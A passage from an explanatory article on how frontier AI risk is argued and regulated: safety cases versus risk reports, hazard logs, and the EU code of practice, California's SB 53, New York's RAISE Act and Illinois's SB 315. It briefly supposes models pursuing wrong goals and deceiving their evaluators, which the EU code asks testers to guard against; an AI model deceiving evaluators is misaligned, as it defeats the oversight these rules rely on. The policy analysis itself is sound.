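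They also criticise AI researchers for defining hazards too narrowly. Some proposals count only harms that involve thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under such a definition, a model that pursues the wrong goal would not be a hazard until it could cause a disaster of that size, but an engineer would want to record the fault much earlier.

Others prefer a lighter approach. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team assigned to argue that a model is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. A team writing a risk report can instead conclude that the danger is high. Risk reports are also quicker to write, which matters to a company that replaces its models every few months. If a company will proceed anyway, the public learns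 more from an honest estimate of the danger than from an unfinished argument for safety.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case already consists of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. They agree that a safety case used merely to rubber-stamp a decision is worthless, and call this "paper safety".

Hazard logs and named risk owners seem worth adopting under either approach, because they take little effort. A named owner of the bioweapon filters might have noticed much sooner that the filters were off for contractors. But these methods organise evidence without making it stronger. In the example safety case by Feakins and colleagues, the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the evidence for it comes from existing AI safety research. A reviewer would still have to ask how likely the same results would be if the system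 were dangerous.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a standard of evidence. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must define in advance which severe risks they will accept, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk meets that definition. They must also send the EU's AI Office their reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which are in effect possible defeaters.

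The code also requires testers to try to bring out a model's full capabilities and reduce the chance that the model deceives them. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, twice as long as the company's outside specialists had. Under its baseline rule, a developer can do less for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. But the code sets no minimum level of confidence, and each developer defines acceptable risk for itself.

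California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a summary of their risk assessment for each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that honestly published weak evidence could therefore comply.

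New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide what evidence showed that a risk was reasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

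Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such audits usually compare what a company did with what its own framework promised. An auditor could confirm that the company gave its outside specialists the two weeks it had promised them, but would have no legal standard for judging whether two weeks was enough.
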